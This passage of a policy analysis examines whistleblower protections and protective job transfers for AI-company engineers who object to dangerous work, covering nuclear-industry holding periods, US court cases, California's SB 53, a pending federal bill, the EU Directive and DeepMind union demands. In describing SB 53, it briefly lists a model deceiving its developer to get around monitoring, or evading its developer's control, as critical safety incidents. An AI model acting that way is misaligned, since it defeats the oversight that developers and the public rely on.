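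The employer could choose whether the worker spent the holding period in the old job, in a new one or at home on paid leave. This was a problem because a company accused of punishing someone could respond by moving them again. The Commission proposed that if the Department of Labor later found in the worker's favour, having kept them out of the old job would not count as further discrimination, as long as the worker had agreed to the holding period, pay and benefits had continued, and the employer then gave the old job back "without career prejudice".

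Few of the 31 responses supported the wider plan. *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the Commission's senior staff official, summarised the objections of the industry's trade association. The association argued that compulsory holding periods would encourage baseless complaints, discourage early settlements and interfere with management, and that the Commission probably lacked the legal power to require them. A local branch of an electrical workers' union supported the plan. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed it because it thought existing rules were enough if the Commission enforced them, but took no position on holding periods.

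The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* (1998) ended the attempt, citing possible legal problems and the potential for abuse, but the Commission continued to recommend voluntary holding periods. Callan's summary gives no examples of abuse, although there was little chance to observe any without a compulsory scheme. The Commission's notices also don't include the number of plants that had tried voluntary holding periods, so they are better evidence of how to design a holding period than of whether one works.

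### Whistleblowers who ask to move

US law has a transfer provision for whistleblowers, but it covers only federal employees. Congress added it in 1989 as section 3352 of *Government Organization and Employees* in the U.S. Code. An agency filling a post may give preference to a whistleblower who applies to transfer from the same agency or another one. The post must have the same "status and tenure" as the old job, and the section doesn't mention pay.

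A worker gets the transfer preference only after the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employment disputes, finds that an agency took a prohibited action against them because of a protected disclosure. The worker then has 18 months to use the preference, and can use it for only one transfer. Applicants with veterans' preference still come first. If an agency turns the worker down, it has to give written reasons within 30 days, and the worker can ask the head of the agency to review the decision. The agency "may" give preference but doesn't have to, so it can still refuse the transfer after the review.

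Getting the necessary finding can be hard. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection*, a report by Congress's auditors, notes that investigators closed two-thirds of the reprisal complaints in a 1985 review because they thought nobody could prove the causal link. Congress changed the standard of proof in 1989, so that figure doesn't describe the current system, but it shows why few people may get a transfer that depends on proving retaliation. It is unclear how often anyone has used section 3352.

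Under South Korea's Act on the Protection of Public Interest Whistleblowers, in force since 2011, an employer must give preferential consideration to a whistleblower's reasonable request for a transfer or secondment. The worker doesn't have to prove retaliation first. This comes closer to what the engineer wants than either American scheme, because she could ask before anyone had punished her. But the employer doesn't have to grant the request. The Act also covers only reports of breaches of listed statutes, so a report about a dangerous but legal plan would probably fall outside it. As with the American preference, it is unclear how much difference the provision makes in practice.

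The Korean Act also treats a transfer against the whistleblower's will as a forbidden reprisal. American law likewise treats a transfer as a remedy in some cases and a punishment in others. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices* lists "a detail, transfer, or reassignment" among personnel actions (a detail is a temporary posting), and a federal agency may not use any of these to punish a protected disclosure.

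### Same pay, worse job

Sheila White drove a forklift at a Burlington Northern rail yard in Memphis, where she was the only woman in her department. In September 1997 she complained that her supervisor had told her women shouldn't be working there. The company suspended the supervisor for ten days. It also moved White from the forklift to ordinary track work at the same pay, explaining that colleagues thought a more senior man should have the cleaner, less arduous job. The company later suspended her without pay for 37 days over alleged insubordination, then reinstated her with back pay after she challenged the suspension.

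The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict in her favour in *Burlington Northern v. White* in 2006. It held that a worker claiming retaliation under the Civil Rights Act must show that the employer's action was "materially adverse", meaning that it might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from making or supporting a complaint of discrimination. Not every change of duties meets that test, but the jury had evidence that track work was dirtier and harder than the forklift job, which required more qualifications and carried more prestige. The railway argued that both jobs fell under the same job description, but the Court didn't accept this as a complete defence.

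The back pay did not make the suspension lawful either. White had spent more than a month, including Christmas, not knowing whether she would be paid again, and the Court thought a reasonable worker might well stay silent to avoid that. This is a good argument for holding periods, in which the worker is still paid during the dispute.

*Muldrow v. City of St. Louis*, decided in 2024, also concerned a transfer at the same pay. Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, had worked in plain clothes in the department's Intelligence Division for nine years when a new commander moved her to a uniformed post and replaced her with a man. She kept her rank and salary but lost her position on an FBI task force, the unmarked car that came with it and her regular weekday schedule. In her new job, she supervised patrol officers and worked some weekends.

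Lower courts had rejected her claim because these losses weren't serious enough. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back. It held that a worker who challenges a transfer as sex discrimination has to show "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but the harm need not be significant.

This test is easier to meet than the one in White's case, but Muldrow alleged sex discrimination. The Court explained that retaliation claims under the same Act still require a materially adverse action, because they are meant to stop employers from scaring people out of complaining. An engineer whose company moved her for reporting a hazard would be alleging retaliation, and she would first need a statute that protects her report. If that statute used White's test, she could argue that losing access to important research would deter a reasonable engineer from reporting, even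 with her salary intact.

### Telling protection from punishment

The cases and schemes suggest asking who requested the transfer, whether the worker freely agreed to it, whether the new work is comparable, and whether the worker can return. No statute or court decision combines these questions into a single test.

Whether the worker asked for the transfer matters because it is the easiest fact to check. An employer that moves someone who never asked should have to explain why, in writing, at the time. But a request alone doesn't establish consent, because a manager can make the present job so unpleasant that the worker asks to leave. To consent freely, the worker needs a tolerable alternative to the transfer and some time to think about it.

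Comparable work means more than equal salary. White's case depended partly on prestige and qualifications, and Muldrow's on her schedule, car and task-force role. For an AI engineer, the equivalents probably include her grade, the difficulty of the work, her access to models and computing power, and her chances of promotion. The right to return shows whether the company regards the move as a response to the hazard or as a way to get rid of her. The nuclear proposal required both agreement and restoration for this sort of reason. A transfer can still be protective if the worker herself decides not to go back.

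Suppose the engineer asks in writing to leave the run. Her company offers her a choice between a team that builds training software for smaller models and one that tests released products. She takes the first, at the same grade and with similar access to computing power, and the company agrees in writing that she can have her old job back if somebody fixes the isolation. This is a protective transfer, even if an outside reviewer later concludes that the isolation had been adequate.

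In another scenario, she reports the problem but doesn't ask to move. The next morning, her manager says the team needs to "reduce friction" and assigns her to internal documentation at the same salary. She can't refuse, the work uses little of her training, and nobody mentions a return. Her colleagues may conclude that reporting a hazard could get them moved too. If a law protected her report and used White's standard, she would have a good argument that the move was materially adverse, though she would still have to connect it to the report.

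The company might have a legitimate reason for the second transfer. Perhaps she and her manager had stopped speaking, and the work was suffering. The nuclear proposal allowed for employers sometimes needing to reassign people for legitimate reasons, including safety, but workers would have kept their pay while the reason was in dispute. Keeping her pay would not protect her standing. The company could have asked her whether she wanted to move, and offered her comparable work, before deciding that she had to be the one to move.

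The case is harder if she does ask to leave the run and her manager offers only one job, in customer support. She has until Friday to accept. If she declines, she stays on the run, and he will treat any further objection as a refusal to work. She signs a form confirming that the transfer is voluntary.

The engineer signed the request to move to customer support because the alternative was to keep doing work she believes is dangerous. The new job is well below her skills, but the record would show only a request, a signature and an unchanged salary. Part 90 addresses a similar problem by limiting where an operator can send a miner without written consent. An AI company could similarly be required to offer a comparable technical post first, so that the engineer's signature would matter only if she preferred something else. She should also be able to change her mind after a few weeks and claim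 the comparable post, without returning to the work she objected to.

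## What AI whistleblower laws say about transfers and pay

An engineer who wants to challenge a transfer to documentation work, or to insist on a better transfer, first needs a law that covers her. The AI laws and bills differ a lot in whom they cover, which concerns they protect, and whether they forbid an unwanted transfer or pay cut. None appears to give a worker the right to demand a transfer with pay.

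### What is in force and what is pending

The California Legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the act deals with published safety plans and incident reports, but it also added a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers many areas of EU law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended it to people who report breaches of that Act. Each member state writes the directive's minimum rules into its own law, so an engineer in Dublin would bring her claim under Irish law. Google DeepMind's staff in London are outside the EU and have to rely on British whistleblowing law.

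The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. He chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups urging that committee's chairman to support the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Grassley also tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500 still listed the bill as pending on 5 November.

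*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still negotiating over chip exports in the final defence bill. The fate of the whistleblower amendment was unclear. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats will control both houses from January and several of them co-sponsored the Grassley bill, so someone may well reintroduce it.

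A third federal text, the Great American AI Act, was a June 2026 discussion draft with its own whistleblower protections. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Its two sponsors later split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven bills with most of its contents cleared a House committee in July, while its main safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. One sponsor's office told Saxena that the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which might have put SB 53's employee protections in doubt.

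That threat has since receded. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act with two new rival bills on 4 December and found that none of the three would override stronger state laws. To become law, the draft's whistleblower section would have to be included in one of these bills or a new one.

### Whom the laws cover

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The employer must be a frontier developer, meaning it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

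It is hard to tell whom this definition covers. A safety tester is presumably covered and a recruiter isn't, but an engineer who writes training software may or may not be. Contractors and outside auditors are excluded. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

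Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, still covers employees outside the definition. SB 53's main whistleblower section, as published by FindLaw, preserves their right to use section 1102.5 to report violations of the new law. An employer that retaliates is liable for damages and a civil penalty of $10,000. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), workers who win have also been able to recover their legal fees since 2020. But section 1102.5 protects reports of broken laws, so it doesn't help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

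The federal bill is much broader, covering current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, including those that only use AI. Sayidali and colleagues praise the defence-bill amendment for adding contractors, but the original bill already includes them. Both versions cover only workers the company pays.

The EU Directive has no such condition. It covers employees, self-employed people, volunteers, unpaid trainees and anyone working under a company's contractors or suppliers, provided they learned about the breach through work. It also protects former staff and job applicants. An outside evaluator with an unpaid partnership would be much more likely to be protected in Paris than in San Francisco.

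New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to contain no whistleblower section. But section 740 of the state's older Labor Law protects employees who report, object to or refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. This is unusually close to what the engineer wants, since her employer couldn't lawfully punish her for refusing to work on the run, though it wouldn't have to find her other work.

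Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, doesn't appear to create a right to transfer. An engineer there could also seek protection under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has covered some reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

### Which concerns count

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a violation of the law's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human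 oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and doesn't have to prove it. Even so, she would need some basis for thinking that the damage could be that large, which is hard to estimate for an accident that hasn't happened. A purely financial disaster could also raise a difficult question, because the danger must be to public health or safety even if the loss exceeds $1 billion. (The law excludes falls in the value of equity from that sum, so a collapse in a company's share price wouldn't count.)

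The federal bill has no minimum number of casualties. It protects reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. For decades, federal employees have had protection for reporting substantial and specific dangers. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared the two measures, gives the example of an employee revealing that some models induce emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. That would probably not count as a catastrophic risk in California, but it could well be a danger to public health under the federal bill.

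Gitau and colleagues object to the bill's phrase about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and that the company responded inadequately, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. The problem is real, but they may overstate it. The bill also protects information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is a violation, so a court might only require her to have had good reason to think the response inadequate. Deleting the phrase, as they propose, would remove the uncertainty.

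In the EU, the concern must be about a breach of law, but a reasonable suspicion that a breach is very likely to happen also counts. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks from a model's development, so a warning about a dangerous model can also be a report of a legal breach.

### Unwanted transfers and pay cuts

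The EU Directive is the most explicit about transfers. Article 19 requires member states to prohibit retaliation and lists examples, including "transfer of duties, change of location of place of work, reduction in wages". The list also includes withheld promotion, withheld training and poor performance assessments, which would cover several ways to damage a researcher's career without cutting her salary.

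A transfer of duties isn't always retaliation, though. Under the Directive, retaliation must be prompted by a report, and it must be something that causes or may cause unjustified detriment to the person who made the report. If the engineer asks for a comparable job and gets one, there is no obvious detriment.

The federal bill doesn't mention transfers, but under it an employer may not "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass, or in any other manner discriminate" against a worker in the terms and conditions of employment because of a protected report. Pay cuts and demotions plainly fit that wording. For a sideways move at the same salary, a court would have to decide how much harm the worker needs to show. It might borrow the test from Sheila White's case, which is whether the move would deter a reasonable worker from reporting.

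SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate but doesn't define retaliation, which leaves even more to the courts. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a note for employers, Greenberg Traurig interprets the ban as covering "retaliatory adverse employment actions" and advises companies to review any such action against a covered employee. Whether reassignment at full pay is adverse would again depend on the details of the new job.

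The laws also differ on who must prove the reason for the move. In California, a worker must show that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have moved her anyway for legitimate reasons. The federal bill works in much the same way. Article 21 of the Directive is more generous to workers. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the report caused the detriment, and the employer has to justify what it did.

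Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include a presumption of retaliation too, covering any punishment within 90 days of a report. They take the idea from SB 497, another California law.

### Remedies, and how soon they arrive

Under the federal bill, a worker would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back with the seniority she would otherwise have had, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

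The bill gives workers up to six years from the retaliation to go to court, or three years from when they learned the key facts, but they must first file a complaint with the department. The bill borrows the procedure for that complaint from an aviation whistleblower law with a 90-day deadline, and doesn't clearly replace that deadline. An engineer who waited four months to see how the new job turned out could lose her claim.

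The bill seems to provide some interim relief through the aviation procedure, despite the common criticism that it provides no early injunction and so helps only people who have already won. If the department's initial investigation finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, the department issues a preliminary order that can reinstate the worker, and the employer's objections don't suspend the reinstatement. The worker still has to wait for the investigation, however, and in 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a preliminary order of this kind in a corporate-fraud case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting officials ask a court for a temporary order once they have reasonable cause to suspect retaliation.

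SB 53 already lets the employee ask a California court for an order herself. The court must grant appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. In deciding whether an order is just, it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The nuclear regulator's proposed holding period would have started without a judge's order.

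The section provides for legal fees and injunctions but doesn't list back pay or damages, although Greenberg Traurig assumes in its note that employees can claim damages. The EU Directive requires full compensation under national law and access to interim relief "as appropriate", so how quickly a worker can get a temporary order depends on the country.

### What critics want to add

Sayidali and colleagues emphasise silencing agreements. The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but it wouldn't stop the company from asking staff to sign one. Many people who sign don't know that such a clause is unenforceable, so they stay quiet. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits impeding reports to the agency, including through an agreement that nobody enforces. One case under that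 rule ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by forbidding developers to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

Gitau and colleagues would cover unpaid testers by extending the federal bill to anyone with access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. They would also widen the definition of employer to include any organisation that can influence the tester's work through a contract. Otherwise, a developer could respond to an unwelcome finding by cutting off the tester's access, which isn't dismissal or demotion in the ordinary sense.

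They also want the bill to state that back pay includes equity, which can be a large part of an AI researcher's earnings. Courts have sometimes awarded lost stock options as damages but have also called such losses speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* a court held that stock options were not wages. Without clearer wording, a company could transfer an engineer at full salary, reduce her future share grants and argue that it had not cut her pay.

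Some of their other amendments would matter to particular workers:

- The bill would cover breaches of state AI laws, so an engineer who reported a violation of SB 53 would have federal protection too.
- An employer that withdrew a worker's visa sponsorship because of a report would be retaliating, and the worker could stay and work for up to two years while the case continued.
- Workers could go public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent.

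Companies that retaliated would also face fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation.

Narrower drafting may make a law easier to pass. An analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as a light-touch measure focused on transparency and "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. This description supports the law as a whole rather than its definition of a covered employee, but the same political argument applies to that definition. California's narrow protections are in force, while the broader federal ones have been pending since May 2025.

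Another argument against protecting more employees is that each additional person who may disclose a developer's information adds some risk of leaking trade secrets. Gantt takes this seriously but thinks the federal bill protects companies well enough. He is probably right, because both SB 53 and the federal bill protect disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, not to the press. The argument is stronger against the proposal on going public.

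### The engineer under three sets of rules

In California, the engineer's protection depends first on her job. She is probably a covered employee if she is responsible for managing the risks of the training run, but probably not if she only writes training code. If she is covered, her complaint to her manager counts as a report. Either way, she would struggle to show that she had reason to expect a catastrophe as large as SB 53 requires. She thinks the model could reach outside systems, but an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be unlikely to injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

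She might do better to read her employer's published safety framework. SB 53 penalises large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) for failing to follow their own frameworks. If the company has promised to isolate training runs and hasn't isolated this one, she has a violation to report, and section 1102.5 could protect her even if she isn't a covered employee. If the framework is vague about isolation, she may have no protected report to make.

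The federal bill would suit her better. It would cover her whatever her duties were, and she could point to a particular run and a weakness in its network. The company would reply that her manager had considered the problem and found the safeguards adequate, which is the defence that worries Gitau and colleagues. The outcome would probably depend on whether she had good reason to think his answer inadequate.

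If she worked in Dublin, she would need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to reduce systemic risk. Her employer could argue that the Act generally exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market. She could answer that the Act's duties for the most capable models also cover risks from development. If she won that argument, she would be in the strongest position of the three, because moving her to documentation the morning after her report would be a transfer of duties that the company would have to justify.

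The transfer to customer support is harder to challenge under all three, because she asked to move and signed a form. The federal bill and the EU Directive prevent workers from waiving their rights by agreement, so the form wouldn't bar a claim, but it would still be evidence that nobody forced her to move.

If she asks for a comparable job and the company says no, none of the three helps her get off the training run, because the company hasn't demoted her or cut her pay.

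### A ban on one transfer is not a right to another

If a company has made a worker's position worse because she reported a concern, the usual remedy under a law against retaliation is to restore her earlier position. This is the wrong remedy for someone who wants to leave a dangerous project. Suppose an engineer is moved from a training run to documentation and proves that the move was a punishment. The court could order the company to return her to the training run she wanted to leave. Double back pay might be worth nothing, since her salary never fell. She could claim compensation for other harm, but she couldn't claim a post on another team.

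A right to a protective transfer would apply when a worker objects to the work she is doing, and it would entitle her to a suitable new job at the same pay. The company might owe her the transfer even if it had treated her well.

The two rules can also conflict. If any adverse move within 90 days of a report counted as retaliation by default, a cautious company might refuse to move the engineer, even at her own request, in case she later complained about the new job. A law could avoid this by treating a transfer as lawful if the worker asked for it in writing, could choose a comparable post and could return. South Korea's whistleblower law already has both kinds of rule, although employers there can refuse a requested transfer.

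## Designs for a guarantee at AI companies

Anyone who wanted to give the engineer a right to a protective transfer would have to decide:

- what triggers the move, which could be a written report of a hazard, a refusal to do the work, or a request without reasons
- who certifies that the trigger has occurred
- where the worker goes, and how far that is from the disputed work
- what the worker keeps besides salary, such as grade, share grants and access to computing power
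- how long the move lasts, and whether the worker can return
- who pays
- whether anybody has to investigate the concern

These choices affect each other. If a worker can get only a comparable job at the same pay, few people will lie to get it, so the trigger can be easy to meet. If the worker can get a year at home on full salary, the employer will want proof. The investigation is easy to forget because the transfer can go ahead without it.

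### Microsoft's offer in 2018

In October 2018, Microsoft was bidding for JEDI, a cloud-computing contract with the US Department of Defense. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended the bid in *Technology and the US military* (2018). He accepted that some employees might not want to work on certain projects, and wrote that the company supported "talent mobility" for those who wanted a different project or team "for whatever reason". He added that Microsoft often had open jobs and that its human resources staff could help people look for one.

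Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) summarised this as a commitment to work with objectors on a transfer, which is stronger than what Smith wrote. He told objectors that they could use the company's ordinary internal job market. He didn't promise that they would find a post, leave the disputed project by a certain date or keep the same pay. An engineer with scarce skills could probably move quickly, while a less sought-after colleague might stay on the project for months.

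An advantage of the offer is that nobody has to judge the objection. An objector looks like any other employee who changes teams, which may matter to someone who fears being seen as a troublemaker. The offer also costs the company very little and leaves almost nothing to abuse. But a worker who changes teams because they think a system is dangerous doesn't have to tell anyone why, so the company may never learn of the concern.

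### What DeepMind's London staff want

The Google DeepMind union drive has produced a more specific demand: a right to abstain from projects that violate workers' "personal moral or ethical standards" (Weatherbed, *Google DeepMind workers are unionizing over AI military contracts*, 2026). Staff included it in a letter to management on 5 May 2026 that also asked for recognition of two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) calls this a "right of moral refusal", and a DeepMind employee writing for ZNetwork describes it as the ability to "step away" from such work.

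None of these descriptions mentions pay or what a worker who abstains would do instead. The organisers may assume that salaries would continue, since someone who abstains from one project still has a job. But a clause with only this wording might let the company give the worker a poor performance rating, or leave her without real work until the next round of redundancies.

The dispute is mainly about military use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, the union drive began in February 2025, when Google's parent company dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. Steinhorn reports that the organisers particularly want to withdraw from work on technology that could let governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. One DeepMind employee told her that people in the United States worry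 more about existential risk from AI than about military contracts.

The demand is worded broadly enough to cover the engineer with the badly isolated training run, who could argue that exposing strangers to an avoidable risk violates her ethical standards. If negotiators narrowed the demand to a list of military projects, she could no longer rely on that argument.

The talks have moved slowly. According to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026), Google first replied that there had been "no vote to unionize". Only CWU members at DeepMind had voted, with 98% in favour. On 19 May the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a window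 of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend.

On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. The CWU's John Chadfield complained that management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. The committee first has to decide whether the unions have enough support. On 1 December staff were still waiting to vote.

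In its public statements during these talks, Google did not address the right to abstain. In May a spokesperson said the company had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Staff told Steinhorn that Google now argues they can negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, which would give them no say over contracts and technologies.

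The law gives Google some support. The British government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* says the unions' right to apply to the committee comes from an Act of 1992. When a union wins recognition that way, the Act requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to more. Google might therefore be able to refuse to discuss who can leave a project but still have to negotiate over the pay of those who do. The unions could find it easier to win pay retention than the right to leave a project.

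Even a generous reassignment clause would not have kept Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October. She already worked in what she called a "good" area of the company, using machine learning to help electricity grids route power, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. After Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working for a while. She objected to the company as a whole, so no other job there would have been better for her.

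Other staff may have a milder version of this problem. The employee writing for ZNetwork points out that modern models generalise well beyond what their builders intended, so people can contribute to military AI without working on a military project. Anyone who improves Gemini, Google's main AI model, arguably contributes to every use of it. A clause would have to define how directly a worker must contribute to the disputed use before she can abstain.

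The company's strongest objection would probably be that nobody can test a personal standard. One engineer's abstention would barely disrupt a team of forty, but if thirty abstained, the project would stop. Some organisers might welcome that. The wider campaign has considered "research strikes", in which staff would withhold work on Google's AI products. Negotiators could reduce the disruption by requiring a few weeks' handover, although an engineer who thinks the work is dangerous would then have to continue it for those weeks.

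### Objections of conscience

The DeepMind demand resembles an idea from Whittney Barth, who teaches at Emory Law School. In *Q&A* (Van Witsen, 2026), an interview for the university's news site, she explains that US civil rights law protects workers' religious beliefs but not purely political or social ones. To illustrate this protection, she gives the example of a worker who feared a biometric hand reader would leave him "marked" with the biblical sign of the Beast. A jury decided his employer should have accommodated him, and an appeals court agreed.

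Barth became interested in the subject after Google suspended and later fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Lemoine has said that his spiritual beliefs partly inspired this view. An engineer with an equally deep but secular objection would not have the protection given to religious objections.

She would close this gap by borrowing from US health care law, which protects some providers who refuse, for religious or moral reasons, to take part in certain procedures. Her version would cover only tech workers who develop AI. She starts with them because they see the technology as it develops and can raise concerns about it.

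This design appeals to workers because they don't have to prove that anything is dangerous. The certifier only has to judge whether a worker's conviction is sincere. An insincere objector could abuse this, but would gain little more than a change of duties.

Critics of the health care rules worry about harm to third parties. Barth thinks this is a smaller problem in technology. She is probably right about most refusals to build something, but if a safety tester refused to check whether a model could help make weapons, and nobody else could run the test, the public might be worse off. Barth also accepts that resistance from employees could stop a company from developing a technology as it wants, though she doubts that her proposal would necessarily hinder innovation.

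Her main concern in the interview is that objectors could lose their jobs or suffer other penalties. She doesn't say what work they would do instead or what they would earn. A conscience rule also gives the employer no reason to investigate. A colleague can check the network if the engineer says that the isolation is faulty, but not if the engineer says only that the work is against her conscience, so the company may learn less than it would from an ordinary complaint.

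### Speak-up policies

AI companies mostly provide channels for reporting concerns. Google says its staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels, IBTimes UK reports, and OpenAI has pointed to its anonymous hotline. In California, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on the investigation of their concerns. Using these channels can lead to an investigation, but it doesn't entitle a worker to different duties. It is unclear whether any frontier developer promises reassignment in an internal policy.

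Workers who use a channel may also not get a satisfactory answer. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, said he had complained about the company's lifetime ban on criticism in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing had changed. He left in October over Google's military work. His disclosure was about a contract, so it doesn't show how the company handles warnings about models.

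A company could publish its guarantee in its frontier safety framework, the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A promise to move objectors "where appropriate" would similarly let the company decide when it applies.

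In California, a large developer that breaks a firm promise could be fined up to $1 million. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a fine wouldn't give the engineer a new post.

Their results also suggest that few companies have an obvious internal certifier. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. These scores measure what companies have published, so some may have better arrangements in practice.

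### Paying staff through a pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay, makes a proposal that looks much more generous. If a company stopped work on its most capable models because they had become too dangerous, the people training them might have nothing to do, and rival companies would want to hire them. The essay recommends giving these workers plenty of warning, other projects, or several years of paid time off.

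The benefits are similar to those of reassignment with pay retention, but the purpose is different. Staff receive them when the company decides to pause, and may think the pause is a mistake. The payments are meant to keep them from taking their skills to a company that hasn't paused, and to make leaders less afraid that a pause would cause a staff revolt. An engineer who objects to a project that is still going ahead would not receive them.

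One reader of the essay replied that every employee should have a "pause role", meaning a project or team they already know they would join. If a company kept a list of such roles for objectors, a manager couldn't claim that customer support was the only vacancy. Another reader replied that software companies reorganise all the time, so moving people is easier than it sounds.

The second idea concerns shares, which may lose much of their value if a company stops its most valuable work. Staff therefore have a financial reason to oppose a pause. One reply recommends paying people mainly in money that would keep its value, and another suggests buying back the shares employees already hold. Transferring the engineer wouldn't affect the share price in this way, but her future share grants might shrink, so her guarantee would have to cover them explicitly.

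Cost is a serious objection to years of paid leave. Another objection is that a company that pauses gives up its lead while spending its reserves on people who don't work, and that newcomers would eventually acquire the same skills. Moving workers to other projects would be cheaper than leave because the company would still get some work from them.

### Paid exit and an industry fund

Paid exit and an industry fund are hypothetical here, but each would deal with a gap in the other designs.

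Paid exit would suit someone like Liguori, who objects to the whole company. She would resign with, say, six months' salary and any shares due to vest in that time. People who were planning to leave anyway would have an incentive to claim an objection, so the company would probably limit the sum or require that the worker had already raised the concern in writing. The company should not make the payment conditional on silence, which OpenAI's exit agreements required until 2024.

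Frontier developers would all contribute to an industry fund, which would pay workers whose employer had no suitable post for them. The fund could also support outside testers. Coal mining has a loose precedent, in which companies pay a federal tax into a fund for miners disabled by black lung when no mine operator is liable. But a company with many objectors would pass the cost to its competitors, which would weaken its incentive to fix hazards unless companies with more claims paid more.

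### An analogy from nuclear power: a holding period

An AI company could adapt the nuclear regulator's holding period by making the trigger a written safety report and a request to leave the project, instead of an allegation of retaliation. The time limits below are invented:

1. The engineer names the project and the hazard, and explains why she thinks it is dangerous. She doesn't have to prove it.
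2. Within two working days the company moves her to a comparable post. She keeps her salary and grade, and her shares continue to vest.
3. A reviewer from outside the project's management investigates and gives her a written answer within 30 days.
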